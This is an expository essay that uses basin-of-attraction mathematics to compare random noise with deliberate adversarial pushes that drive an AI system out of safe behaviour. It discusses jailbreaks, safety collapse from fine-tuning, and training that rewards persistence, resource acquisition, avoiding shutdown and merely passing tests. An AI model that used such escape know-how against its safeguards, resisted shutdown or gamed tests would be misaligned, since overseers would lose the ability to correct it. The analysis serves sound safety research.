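# Leaving Safe Behavior: Adversarial Disturbances Versus Random Noise

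## Safe behavior as a basin, and two kinds of disturbance

A basin of attraction is a set of starting points from which a system, left alone, ends up in the same stable behavior. The term comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time under a given rule. Ecologists use it to describe how much disturbance a lake can take before it turns from clear to murky. AI safety researchers similarly say that an AI system is inside a basin if it behaves safely and returns to safe behavior after a small disturbance.

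An accident can push a system out of its basin of safe behavior, and so can a person who has looked for the easiest way to do it. A system that is very unlikely to leave its basin by accident can still be very easy to push out on purpose, so the two cases need separate mathematics.

### State, basin and edge

The state $x$ of a system is a list of numbers that describes it at one moment. Its dynamics are a rule, $f$, that gives the speed and direction in which the state moves from wherever it is. A disturbance, $w$, is any push that the dynamics do not themselves produce. Together they give

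$$dx/dt = f(x) + w.$$

With $w$ at zero, the system follows $f$ alone and ends up at an attractor. Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo (2021), in *Resilience of Dynamical Systems*, define a local attractor as a closed and bounded set that the dynamics map onto itself and that draws in every state within some fixed distance of it over time. Its basin is the set of all starting states whose long-run limit lies in the attractor. The edge is the boundary of the basin, and escape means crossing the edge, after which the system no longer returns by itself. Such a basin is always an open set, so every state inside it has some room on all sides, though the room may be tiny, and a small enough kick never pushes the system out.

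The simplest useful example has one variable and the rule $f(x) = x - x^3$. The state can rest at $-1$, $0$ or $+1$, where $f$ is zero, but any small push away from $0$ grows. Here $-1$ is the safe state and $+1$ is the unsafe one. Between $-1$ and $0$, $f$ is negative, so the state moves back toward $-1$. Between $0$ and $+1$, $f$ is positive, so the state moves toward $+1$. The safe basin is therefore all the negative numbers, and its edge is $0$.

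Close to the safe state, a displacement decays quickly, like $e^{-2t}$, because the slope of $f$ there is $-2$. Close to the edge, the state moves slowly. After a kick from $-1$ to $-0.1$, it takes about three units of time to get back to $-0.9$, and after a kick to $+0.1$ it takes just as long to reach $+0.9$. Only the second kick leads to an escape, but for a while an observer would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

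Nolting and Abbott (2015), in *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials*, picture such a system as a ball rolling on a hilly surface. In the example, the surface is $U(x) = x^4/4 - x^2/2$, with valleys at $-1$ and $+1$ and a hilltop at $0$, a quarter of a unit higher. A ball at the bottom of one valley stays there unless something disturbs it. Every system with one variable can be described by a surface in this way, but systems with more variables almost never can.

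With more variables, the edge also has a shape. In the Duffing oscillator, which Krakovská and colleagues use as an illustration, the same force $x - x^3$ acts on a body that has a velocity and is slowed by friction. The three resting places are the same, but the edge is now a curve in the plane of positions and velocities. Whether a kick moves the body out of the basin depends on its direction as well as its size.

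### Four places to push a language model

For a language model, the state $x$ can be the text in its context, its internal activations, its weights, or the design of its successor. The basin picture fits some of these much better than others.

In a text conversation, a chatbot reads everything so far, adds a reply, and then reads the longer conversation, so its output feeds back as input and each turn is one time step. A jailbreak is a disturbance to that input that makes a safety-trained model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Whether conversations have basins is less clear than some of the literature suggests. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for up to 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. The debates began alike and drifted into end regions that differed between models, which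 they call "attractor-like" by analogy. Their main separation score exceeds one for every model, but it always would, because the distance in the numerator includes the model's own spread. Even two identical clusters would score two. Their repeat runs are better evidence, because conversations with new random seeds ended in comparable regions.

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model's word probabilities had diverged from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, at each turn, and regressed the change in this divergence on its current value. They argue that a negative slope reveals a restoring force. All their slopes were negative, and most lay near $-1$. But a slope of exactly $-1$ is also expected with no restoring force, if each turn's divergence is drawn independently from a distribution with mean $m$, because the expected change from a value $D$ is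 then $m - D$. One of their fits has a slope of $-2.44$, which, taken literally, describes swings that grow at every turn. Their data show that divergence stayed bounded over the conversations they ran, but not that a force pulled it back.

The basin picture is closest to literal for activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text, with each layer's output serving as the next layer's input. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) passed whole circles of altered activations through a block of layers. The points bunched together in the regions where activations from real text sat and spread apart in the zones between them. Artificial activations drifted toward the natural regions as they went through more layers. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, refusals occupied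 one basin and compliant answers a neighboring one. A single push into the refusal basin on the first token of a reply made the model refuse a harmless request, and the later tokens stayed in that basin with no further push. This was a full escape from a basin, although toward refusal. The main difference from the textbook is that an attractor is defined by behavior over unlimited time, while a single pass through a model has only a few dozen layers, each with its own rule.

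The pull back can also be weak. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, pushed activations toward an irrelevant topic at every token and counted the replies in which the model openly stopped, restarted and gave a better answer. Llama-3.3-70B did this in 3.8% of replies, and four smaller models did it in under 1%. The count excluded silent recoveries, so the true rates may be higher. The experiment measured recovery of the question's topic, which is different from recovery of safe behavior.

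The cup analogy fits a model's weights less well. Weights are the numbers that training sets, and fine-tuning changes them by training a finished model further on new examples. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random changes to the weights of four open models. Refusals held up throughout a neighborhood of the original weights, which they named a "safety basin", and then collapsed almost in a single step. Yet a changed weight stays where the change left it, so the equation is just $dx/dt = w$, and a better image is a ball on a flat tabletop with a drop at the rim. Small pushes add up on the tabletop, whereas in a cup the ball would roll back between them.

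Further training does exert a force on the model, but not necessarily toward safety. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that when fine-tuning works against a model's safety training, the model quickly returns to the behavior it learned in pre-training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) restates this as a restoring force that is stronger in more deeply aligned models. If this is right, the pre-trained behavior is the bottom of the basin, and safety training holds the model partway up the slope.

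The last candidate for $x$ is the design of a successor, with one generation of AI systems as the unit of time. The researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction from its overseers, would want its successors to match the overseers' preferences better than it does itself. Errors would then shrink from one generation to the next. An ordinary agent would instead pass its distortions on, as *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes him. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* objects that most of the pull comes from engineers who find and fix the flaws they can see. Nobody has measured an $f$ for this case, so the argument for a basin remains theoretical.

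### Noise and adversaries

Random noise is a disturbance that follows a fixed probability distribution, which does not depend on where the edge of the basin lies. An adversarial disturbance is one that someone or something chooses in order to cause escape, using knowledge of the system or feedback from it. Either kind can be large or small. A hurricane that hits a bridge is noise, even though it exerts far more force than a saboteur loosening bolts with a spanner. Appearance also doesn't reliably show which kind a disturbance is, since a string of gibberish may be the product of a long search and a fluent request may make a model behave unsafely by accident.

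We can tell the two kinds of disturbance apart by moving only the edge of the basin. Suppose the edge in the running example shifts from $0$ to $-0.5$. The noise stays the same, and the system escapes more often only because it has less room. An adversary, however, reduces the size of its kicks from 1.01 to 0.51.

Some cases are harder to classify. A user might send a forbidden request repeatedly, changing the wording at random each time. Each attempt taken alone is noise, because its wording doesn't depend on where the edge of the basin is. But the user stops at the first success, and this selection is a crude form of feedback about the edge. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1 - (1-p)^n$. A chance of one in a thousand becomes 63% after a thousand attempts and more than 99% after five thousand. The series of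 attempts as a whole is therefore adversarial, with a budget measured in queries. If a user instead regenerates an answer because the style was dull and gets an unsafe one, the disturbance is noise.

Fine-tuning by someone who means no harm is harder to classify as adversarial or random. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless everyday instructions, and the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Choosing the examples that conflicted least with safety training reduced the damage, but the share stayed above 52%. In versions of the model with extra safety training, ten safety examples brought the share back to zero after a similar collapse. Someone had to supply those examples, as one would expect if the model were on a flat surface rather than in a basin that pulled it back to safe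 behavior.

Results like these look like the work of an adversary, because they would be very surprising if updates pointed in random directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that when safety depends on $d$ directions out of $n$, a random update puts only about $d/n$ of its squared length into them, which is a tiny fraction in a model with billions of weights. The paper cites earlier work in which changing a particular 3% of the weights wrecked safety, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect. Real updates follow the slope of a training objective, and the paper proves that, under certain conditions, the curvature of that objective bends the path into the sensitive directions even when it starts at right angles to them. The paper does not measure this bending, because doing so takes too much computation.

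The fine-tuner still counts as noise under the moving-edge test, because the update comes from the new examples and no part of the procedure looks for the edge. The test can't be applied cleanly to a real network, where the same weights determine both the update and the edge, so nobody can move one while holding the other fixed. Fine-tuning noise also favors some changes to the weights over others. A failure rate measured by fine-tuning on many ordinary datasets would therefore apply to the next ordinary dataset, while a rate measured with evenly spread random changes to the weights would not.

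Training that selects for something other than safe behavior is also a search with feedback, even though nobody involved wants the model to leave the basin. According to Wilbin's summary of an interview with the researcher Max Harms, Harms thinks that nearly every training run also rewards models for persisting, acquiring resources and not being shut down. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* adds that when engineers train against a bad behavior they have noticed, they cannot tell whether they have removed its cause or only taught the model to pass the test. Neither point is a measurement, but together they suggest classifying training by whether leaving the basin increases reward. If it doesn't, the process resembles the harmless fine-tuner. If it does, training will tend to find a way out, and to find it again after the edge has moved, so it belongs with the adversaries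 even though it has no intentions.

If engineers disturb a system at random a million times and it returns to safe behavior every time, they can be fairly confident that a push drawn from that noise distribution has at most a few in a million chance of causing an escape. From such results they can estimate an escape rate, the expected number of escapes per unit of time. An adversary needs only one push that works and fits the budget. Random trials can't rule out such a push, because the set of pushes that cause an escape can have negligible probability without being empty. In the running example, even if the noise is so faint that the expected wait for an escape exceeds a human lifetime, a single kick of 1.01 toward the edge still causes one on the first try. It remains open how much the answers for random noise and for an adversary can differ in a given system, and what else engineers would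 need to know to infer one from the other.

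## Random noise: least-action paths and escape rates

Weak noise can push a system out of its basin even when each kick is far too small to do so alone. Enough kicks have to point the same way within a short time, which is unlikely but eventually happens. Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell worked out around 1970 how long this takes and which route the system follows. *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory* (Yan, 2026) sets out step by step the short calculation on which their theory rests.

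### The cost of a path

Suppose the disturbance is random noise of strength $\varepsilon$:

$$dx = f(x)\,dt + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,dW.$$

Here $W$ is Brownian motion. Its change $\Delta W$ over a short time $\Delta t$ has a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and variance $\Delta t$, and does not depend on the past.

For the state to move with some velocity $v$ other than $f$, the noise has to supply the difference, so $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\Delta W = (v - f)\,\Delta t$. The Gaussian density at that value of $\Delta W$ is proportional to

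$$\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta W^2}{2\Delta t}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{(v-f)^2\,\Delta t}{2\varepsilon}\right).$$

The steps are independent, so their probabilities multiply and the exponents add up. A whole path therefore has a probability of order

$$e^{-S/\varepsilon}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{2}\int \left(\frac{dx}{dt} - f(x)\right)^2 dt.$$

The bracketed expression in the action $S$ is the push $w$, so $S$ is half the time integral of the squared push. A path that follows $f$ has zero action, but every path from the safe state to the edge has positive action because the dynamics pull the state back.

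Any one exact path has probability zero, so "of order" here describes the probability of staying inside a narrow tube around the path. Berglund (2011) explains in *Kramers' law* that $\varepsilon$ times the logarithm of that probability tends to $-S$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. This limit does not capture factors that vary more slowly than the exponential.

Because the action is divided by $\varepsilon$, small differences in action cause large differences in probability when $\varepsilon$ is small. An escape path with action 0.6 is 2.7 times less likely than one with action 0.5 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and 22,000 times less likely when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, nearly all escapes follow the path with the smallest action, called the minimum-action path. *Numerical computation of rare events via large deviation theory* (2018) states that a rare event usually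 occurs "in its least unlikely form". The action of the minimum-action path is the quasipotential barrier, $V$, which is the minimum over all paths from the attractor to the edge, however long they take.

To get from a probability to a waiting time, Berglund cuts time into windows of equal length. Wherever in the basin the state starts, it soon falls back close to the attractor, so each window amounts to a fresh attempt at escape that succeeds with probability of about $e^{-V/\varepsilon}$. The average number of attempts is one over that, which gives

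$$\text{mean escape time} \sim e^{V/\varepsilon},$$

and an escape rate of order $e^{-V/\varepsilon}$. The starting point has dropped out.

The waiting times also follow an exponential distribution, so a system that has stayed safe for years is as likely to escape in the next minute as one just switched on. About 1% of systems escape within the first hundredth of the mean escape time, and about 37% have not escaped by the mean time. If a thousand independent copies run at once, the first escape comes on average after a thousandth of the mean time.

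### The way out is the way in, reversed

For a ball on a hilly surface $U$, where $f = -U'$, we can find the minimum-action path without searching for it. Substituting $-U'$ for $f$ in the action and completing the square gives

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\int\left(\frac{dx}{dt} + U'\right)^2 dt = \frac{1}{2}\int\left(\frac{dx}{dt} - U'\right)^2 dt + 2\int U'\,\frac{dx}{dt}\,dt.$$

The last integral is the total climb from the valley to the edge, $\Delta U$, whatever path the ball takes. The squared term can't be negative, and it vanishes when $dx/dt = U' = -f$. That is the path on which the ball rolls back to the valley, run backward. So the cheapest way out is the way in reversed, and

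$$V = 2\,\Delta U.$$

The same proof works for several variables, with the gradient of $U$ in place of $U'$. Ashwin, Creaser and Tsaneva-Atanasova (2022), in *Quasipotentials for coupled escape problems and the gate-height bifurcation*, confirmed the factor of two numerically for a pair of uncoupled two-state units. No path attains the minimum in finite time. Because $f$ is zero at both the valley and the hilltop, the ideal path would take infinitely long to leave the valley and to reach the hilltop, so real escapes only come close to it.

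In the running example, $\Delta U$ is $1/4$, so $V$ is 0.5. The push along the ideal path is always twice the restoring force. Half of the push cancels that force and the other half moves the state. The push rises from zero to about 0.77 near $x = -0.58$, then falls back to zero at the edge. The stretch from $-0.9$ to $-0.1$ takes about three units of time, the same as the return trip.

Other timings have a larger action. Crossing from $-1$ to $0$ at constant speed has an action of 0.79 if it takes one unit of time, 0.53 if it takes 3.6 units, and 1.04 if it takes 20. A fast crossing needs large pushes, which raise the action sharply because they are squared, while a slow one needs pushes against the restoring force for longer. At $\varepsilon = 0.025$, comparing only the exponential factors, the one-unit crossing is about 100,000 times less likely than the least-action path.

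Where no surface $U$ exists, the reversal rule applies to only part of the dynamics. Yan splits the dynamics into a part that runs straight down the quasipotential (the smallest action needed to reach each state from the attractor) and a part that circulates along its contour lines. The minimum-action path reverses the downhill part but keeps the circulation, so the path out can follow a different curve from the path back in.

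This can affect the barrier as well as the route. In the Maier-Stein model, a standard test case, the state has a second variable $y$, and along the line $y = 0$ the force on $x$ is $x - x^3$, as in the running example. The straight path along this line always has an action of 0.5. But Yan finds that once the parameter controlling the circulation exceeds 3, a path that swings out to one side has a lower action. Someone who modeled only $x$ would then think the system safer than it is.

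### Escape times in the running example

The exponential $e^{V/\varepsilon}$ gives only the order of magnitude. For a surface with two valleys the physicist Hendrik Kramers found the factor in front of it in 1940, though mathematicians did not fully prove the version for many variables until 2004, according to Berglund. In one variable, for noise of strength $\varepsilon$, Kramers' formula is

$$\text{mean escape time} \approx \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{U''(x_{\text{safe}})\,|U''(x_{\text{edge}})|}}\; e^{2\Delta U/\varepsilon}.$$

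The second derivatives measure how sharply the surface curves at the bottom of the valley and at the top of the hill. In the running example they are $2$ and $-1$, so the factor is $2\pi/\sqrt{2}$, or 4.44. The mean escape time is then about $4.44\,e^{0.5/\varepsilon}$, which is 660 time units at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 98,000 at 0.05 and 2.2 billion at 0.025.

These are times to reach the other valley. The mean time to reach the hilltop is half as long, because a state that noise has brought exactly there falls back about half the time. For systems with circulation, Cameron (2018), in *Construction of the quasi-potential for linear SDEs using false quasi-potentials*, quotes an extended formula in which the prefactor also depends on how the circulating flow expands or contracts along the escape path. All of these refinements affect the escape time much less than the exponential factor does.

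The typical size of a kick is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so going from $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to $0.025$ only halves the kicks, but it lengthens the wait for an escape by a factor of 3.3 million. Likewise, a 10% error in $V$ changes the predicted time at $\varepsilon = 0.025$ by a factor of about seven. An estimated escape rate is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of the noise strength, and it doesn't apply to a noisier setting. Engineers who test the system for a million units of time at $\varepsilon = 0.025$ have an over 99.9% chance of seeing no escape. If the real environment has $\varepsilon = 0.05$, they should expect about ten escapes in the next million units.

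Simply simulating the system until it escapes is also slow. Forgoston and Moore (2017), in *A primer on noise-induced transitions in applied dynamical systems*, note that the relative error of such estimates shrinks only as one over the square root of the sample size, so a relative error of 10% takes about a hundred escapes. They recommend biasing the simulated noise toward the likely escape paths and correcting for the bias afterward, which requires knowing roughly where those paths are.

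Another shortcut is to measure escape times at higher noise levels and extrapolate. The logarithm of the mean escape time is close to a straight line in $1/\varepsilon$, with slope $V$. An engineer can time a hundred escapes at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a hundred at $0.05$, then extend the line to estimate the mean escape time at $0.025$ to within about 40%. The two hundred escapes take 10 million units of time in total, whereas a single escape at $0.025$ takes more than 2 billion.

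The shortcut fails if the system has another exit with a lower barrier that is rarely used at the test noise levels but dominates at weaker noise. Suppose a second exit has a barrier of only 0.3, but a prefactor that would make it a thousand times rarer than the main exit if their barriers were equal. Of the hundred escapes at each test level, about one would use it at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about five at $0.05$, few enough to dismiss. At $0.025$ it would account for three-quarters of all escapes, and at $0.0125$ the actual wait would be thousands of times shorter than the line predicts.

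Measuring how quickly a system recovers from small disturbances is even easier, but it can rank systems in the wrong order. In the lake model of Nolting and Abbott, the clear state recovers faster than the murky one, at a rate of 0.90 against 0.80. But the barrier on the surface $U$ is lower for leaving the clear state, 0.036 against 0.047, and in their simulation the lake spent more of its time murky. The mismatch is larger in a plankton model that Yan simulates, where recovery is about twice as fast near one state but the system spends 64% of its time near the other. Recovery speed depends on the shape of the basin near the attractor, while escape depends on the whole climb to the edge. So an AI system's quick recovery from small disturbances is, by itself, weak evidence that it rarely leaves safe behavior.

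### What the result assumes

The escape-time formula holds when the noise is weak and acts in every direction, the dynamics and the noise distribution do not change over time, kicks at different times are independent, and large kicks are as rare as in a Gaussian distribution. Real disturbances can violate any of these conditions.

Noise is weak when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $V$. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, Kramers' formula would give an escape time of 12 units, only a few times longer than an ordinary recovery, so the system no longer settles between attempts and the argument about separate windows no longer holds. Even with somewhat weaker noise, real escapes can depart from the least-action path. In simulations of two coupled units, Ashwin and colleagues found that about 1% of runs returned to the starting state after a partial escape, which would not happen in the weak-noise limit.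 Yan also mentions the onset of turbulence in a fluid between moving plates, where the observed route is not the least-action path, and explains how escape through a wide channel of higher-action paths can be more likely than escape through a narrow channel of lower-action ones.

If the barrier changes over time, its average poorly predicts the escape rate. Suppose that in the running example, at $\varepsilon = 0.025$, the barrier halves for 1% of the time, in stretches long enough for the system to settle. That 1% then produces over 200 times as many escapes as the other 99%. According to *Activated escape of periodically driven systems*, the effect of even a weak periodic force builds up along the escape path and shifts the barrier in proportion to the force's strength. A disturbance whose distribution shifts in response to the system's weak points is no longer noise, which matters when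 fitting a barrier formula to jailbreaks.

We assumed that the kicks were independent over time when we multiplied the probabilities of the steps. If each kick tends to resemble the one before it, one unlucky draw can have the same effect as many independent ones. Messages from one user in a single conversation are correlated in this way because the user's aims and style carry over from turn to turn. Such correlations can shorten or lengthen the escape time. *Kramers's escape rate problem within a non-Markovian description* (2019) reports an effective barrier that falls as the correlations last longer. With weak friction, however, longer correlations also reduce the effective friction, which lowers the escape rate. Fiasconaro and Spagnolo (2009), in *Stability measures in metastable states with Gaussian colored noise*, found two regimes, depending on whether the correlations last longer than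 the system takes to relax. The size of the kicks alone isn't enough to tell which regime applies.

Noise may also be missing in some directions. A push in such a direction has infinite action at that instant, but, as Yan notes, the dynamics may still move the state that way without adding to the action. In the Duffing oscillator, for example, noise that acts only on the velocity still affects the position, because velocity changes position. Cilenti, Cameron and Balachandran (2022), in *Most probable escape paths in periodically driven nonlinear oscillators*, computed escape paths for up to five coupled oscillators of this kind, which they used to model turbine blades. They knew of no rigorous proof that the escape-time formula holds for such systems under periodic forcing.

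Other systems have no such detour. We can add to the running example a second variable that decays to zero and doesn't affect $x$, and apply noise only to that variable. The system then never escapes, however strong the noise is, because $V$ is infinite. But a disturbance acting on $x$ can push it over the edge as easily as before, so the lack of escapes under noise is no evidence about directions in which the noise doesn't act.

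### When large kicks are not so rare

Dropping the Gaussian assumption changes the result most. In *First exit times of solutions of non-linear stochastic differential equations*, Imkeller and Pavlyukevich (2004) added jumps to the Brownian noise. Jumps larger than $y$ arrive at a rate of $y^{-\alpha}/\alpha$, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 2. This distribution is heavy-tailed, so very large jumps are rare but much more common than they would be under a Gaussian. The work was motivated by an earlier analysis of abrupt climate changes in Greenland ice cores, which had found a noise component with $\alpha$ of about 1.75.

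With this noise, escape takes one big jump. Between large jumps the state stays close to the attractor, so it escapes when a single jump covers the whole distance $a$ to the edge. If the noise has amplitude $s$, a jump has to exceed $a/s$, and the mean wait for one is

$$\alpha\left(\frac{a}{s}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The wait grows as a power of $1/s$ instead of exponentially. In the running example, $a$ is 1 and $s$ corresponds to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. With $\alpha = 1.75$, this leading-order formula gives waits of about 13, 24 and 44 units of time at the three noise levels, compared with 660, 98,000 and 2.2 billion for Gaussian noise. Halving the size of the kicks, from the first level to the third, makes the wait 3.4 times longer, compared with 3.3 million times longer for Gaussian noise.

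The height of the barrier does not appear in this formula. If engineers double the restoring force everywhere in the running example, $V$ doubles but the edge stays where it was. This multiplies the wait before escape by more than 200 million under Gaussian noise at $\varepsilon = 0.025$, but barely changes it under heavy-tailed noise, where only moving the edge farther away would help.

*First exit times for Lévy-driven diffusions with exponentially light jumps* (2007) works out the escape times for jumps whose tails fall off exponentially or faster, which lie between these cases. Even noise made of many tiny random events is not quite Gaussian far from its average. Yan shows that for such noise the action of moving at high speed $v$ grows like $v \log v$ instead of $v^2$, so a Gaussian approximation underestimates the probability of fast excursions.

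A tail is hard to measure because its events seldom occur in a test of ordinary length. If most inputs to a chatbot are mild and a few are extremely strange, the jump formula may predict its accident rate better, and engineers who extrapolate from the mild inputs will greatly underestimate that rate.

### Why a rare accident looks planned

When weak Gaussian noise does push a system out, the escapes look alike, because the sequences of kicks close to the minimum-action path are far more likely than almost all the others that would cause an escape. The noise just before an escape therefore has a preferred direction, even though the noise is equally likely to push in any direction overall.

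Chan, Dykman and Stambaugh (2008), in *Paths of fluctuation induced switching*, saw this in a laboratory. They used an alternating voltage to swing a tiny silicon plate hanging from two thin rods. The plate had two stable ways of swinging, with the same amplitude but opposite timing. They added enough white noise to the voltage to make the plate switch between these states about every 10 seconds on average, roughly ten times as long as it took to settle after a disturbance. They recorded more than 6,500 switches.

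The switches followed different trajectories, but all of them lay within a narrow tube. The center of the tube matched the path that the theory predicted with no adjustable parameters. Along most of the tube, the spread of trajectories around the center followed a bell curve, whose width, according to the theory, scales with the square root of the noise strength. The plate was also a system with circulation, and its path out was visibly different from the reverse of its path in.

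*Switching path distribution in multi-dimensional systems* (2008) explains that such measurements take some care when a system has several variables, because nobody knows in advance which states a switch will pass through. Earlier researchers had picked a distant state and studied how the system got there. The newer approach instead selects every trajectory that goes from one attractor to the other.

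In the running example, the noise has to push toward the edge with an average strength of 0.53 for three units of time to take the state from $-0.9$ to $-0.1$ along the ideal path. At $\varepsilon = 0.025$, that is almost six standard deviations from the usual average of zero. An investigator looking at the noise record of one escape would find this push partly hidden by jitter, but averaging over many escapes makes it clear. The push starts gently, is strongest where the system resists most, and eases off near the edge. The noise is random, but it looks like the work of someone who knew the system well because the investigator has discarded all the records in which it pushed some other way and nothing happened.

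Chan and colleagues suggest using this clustering to control the switching rate by acting on the system only near the most probable path. This would lower the escape rate to the rate along the path with the next-lowest action, so the reduction could be large or very small. The least-action path can also change when engineers alter the system. When Ashwin and colleagues raised the coupling strength between their units past about 0.185, the lowest point on the edge of one basin switched to a different place.

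A directed push is therefore poor evidence of an attacker, especially since an attacker with limited energy would choose the same path. Timing is better evidence. Suppose engineers know $V$ and the noise law well enough to expect one escape in 2.2 billion units of time, and the system escapes in the first thousand. Noise of that kind had less than one chance in a million of causing such an early escape, so either someone chose the push or the engineers were wrong about the noise.

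## A chosen disturbance: the smallest budget that forces an escape

An adversary that knows a system well enough can deliberately apply the same sequence of pushes that, in random noise, would only rarely carry the system out of its basin. The size of the disturbance it needs depends on its constraint, which may be a limit on the total energy, the peak size of the push, or the distance it can move the system at once.

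### Escape as a control problem

Optimal control is the branch of control theory that studies how to steer a system with the least effort. Yuan, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal control for sampling the transition path process and estimating rates*, describe escape from a basin as an optimal control problem. A deliberately chosen push $w$ replaces the noise, and the effort is measured by the action. The likeliest escape under weak noise therefore follows the same path as the deliberate escape that takes the least effort.

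The solution is a rule that gives the push for every state the system might be in:

$$w = \nabla Q(x),$$

where $Q(x)$ is the quasipotential, the smallest action that takes the system from the attractor to $x$. The adversary pushes in the direction in which $Q$ rises most steeply, with a strength equal to the slope. In the running example, this is the push of twice the restoring force that we found for noise.

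Noise follows this path only by chance. At $\varepsilon = 0.025$, each fresh attempt succeeds with a probability of about $e^{-V/\varepsilon} = e^{-20}$, or two in a billion. An adversary with a budget for an action slightly above $V$ forces an escape on the first attempt.

We saw that doubling the restoring force everywhere in the running example multiplies the wait for an escape under this noise by more than 200 million, but it only doubles the action the adversary needs. An engineer who measured the improvement by the escape rate would greatly overestimate the added protection against a deliberate push.

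The adversary also doesn't need to follow the ideal path. At the same noise level, random noise is about 130 times less likely to follow a path with an action of 0.62 than the ideal path, which has an action of 0.5. An adversary who takes the worse path needs a 24% larger budget and escapes just as surely.

If the system is already noisy, the adversary can add a push to the noise. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the noise alone would carry the state from $x$ to the unsafe side before it returned to the safe one. Yuan and colleagues prove, for a broad class of systems, that a push of $\varepsilon\,\nabla \ln q$ makes every trajectory cross. The resulting trajectories have the same statistics as natural escapes. The average action of the added push is $\varepsilon \ln(1/q)$. For example, if the noise alone had a one-in-a-million chance of completing the crossing at $\varepsilon = 0.025$,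 the adversary would need an average action of 0.35.

A rough estimate of $q$ is often enough. Yuan and colleagues tried such pushes on several systems, including a noisy Duffing oscillator and a cluster of seven particles. They used the controlled crossings to estimate how often each system would cross on its own, and these estimates agreed with brute-force simulation even where their $q$ was inaccurate. Rates computed directly from the same $q$ were notably less accurate. So an adversary may be able to steer a system out of its basin with a model too crude to predict the system's accident rate directly.

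### Three budgets in the running example

Suppose first that only total energy is limited. The adversary then needs an action just above 0.5. For example, crossing at constant speed in 3.6 units of time takes an action of 0.53.

Now suppose that the push can last forever but cannot exceed a peak size $r$. Under a constant push toward the edge, the state moves until the restoring force balances the push. The restoring force is $|x - x^3|$, which is largest at $x = -1/\sqrt{3}$, or about $-0.58$, where it equals

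$$\frac{2}{3\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.385.$$

A weaker push can never get the state past that point, however long it lasts or however it varies. A push of 0.3, for example, moves the state only as far as $-0.79$. Any constant push above 0.385 overcomes the restoring force everywhere and forces an escape. On the least-energy path, the push peaks at 0.77, exactly twice this threshold, so an adversary limited to a peak of 0.5 can still force an escape but has to use another path and more energy.

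A constant push of 0.5 reaches the edge in about five units of time, with an action of 0.62. That time doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$, whereas noise at $\varepsilon = 0.025$ takes an average of 1.1 billion units to reach the edge.

The last budget allows a single instantaneous kick, which has to cover the whole distance of 1 to the edge. The restoring force has no time to act, so its strength doesn't matter, but the kick takes an extremely large amount of energy. The table compares several ways of getting from the safe state to the edge.

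| Push | Peak size | Time to the edge | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-energy path | 0.77 | unlimited | 0.50 |
| Constant speed | 0.66 | 3.6 | 0.53 |
| Constant push of 0.5 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.62 |
| Constant push of 0.4 | 0.40 | 17 | 1.39 |
| Kick spread over 0.01 time units | about 100 | 0.01 | 50 |

When the peak size is just above the threshold, the state almost stops at $-0.58$, so the crossing takes a long time and a large total push. A time limit would therefore protect the system against an adversary whose push is only just strong enough.

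Repeated kicks connect the last two budgets. If the adversary kicks the state once every $h$ units of time, the size that each kick has to exceed is

$$\kappa(h) = \frac{(e^{2h/3} - 1)^{3/2}}{(e^{2h} - 1)^{1/2}},$$

a formula that Yu and Wang (2026), in *From Flows to Maps*, derive for the mirror image of the running example. With five units between kicks, the system recovers almost fully each time and the kicks have to exceed 0.95. With one unit between them, 0.37 is enough. When $h$ is very small, $\kappa(h)/h$ approaches 0.385, and the kicks amount to a constant push.

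An engineer who knows only the single-kick threshold can badly misjudge the effect of repeated kicks. Krakovská and colleagues describe two model fish populations that settle at 100 kilotonnes, collapse if they fall below 20, and recover equally fast from small losses. If people remove 24 kilotonnes every six months, less than a third of the single loss that would cause collapse, one population survives and the other collapses because it regrows more slowly at intermediate sizes.

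Different kinds of disturbance can also combine to cause an escape. A constant push of 0.3 never causes one by itself, and neither does a single kick of 0.5. But the push holds the state at $-0.79$ and, as long as it continues, moves the point of no return from $0$ to $-0.34$, so a kick of 0.45 is enough. Engineers who test resistance to each kind of disturbance separately would miss this escape, even if both tests were perfect.

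### Intensity of attraction

The peak-size threshold is called the intensity of attraction. Richard McGehee first defined it for systems that move in discrete steps, and *Intensity* (Meyer and McGehee, 2022) extended it to systems that move continuously. The definition uses the set of all states that can be reached from the attractor by a push of peak size at most $r$, in any direction, with any timing and over any length of time. The intensity is the largest $r$ for which this set stays bounded and keeps some distance from the edge.

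In one dimension, the intensity is simply the largest restoring speed between the attractor and the edge. Meyer and McGehee compare two systems with an attractor at $1$ and an edge at $0$. Their rules between those points are

$$f(x) = \frac{\sin(\pi x)}{\pi} \quad\text{and}\quad g(x) = x(1-x).$$

The systems $f$ and $g$ have the same distance to the edge of the basin and recover from small disturbances at the same speed, but $f$ has an intensity of 0.32 and $g$ has an intensity of 0.25. A persistent push of 0.3 therefore drives $g$ out of its basin but can never drive out $f$.

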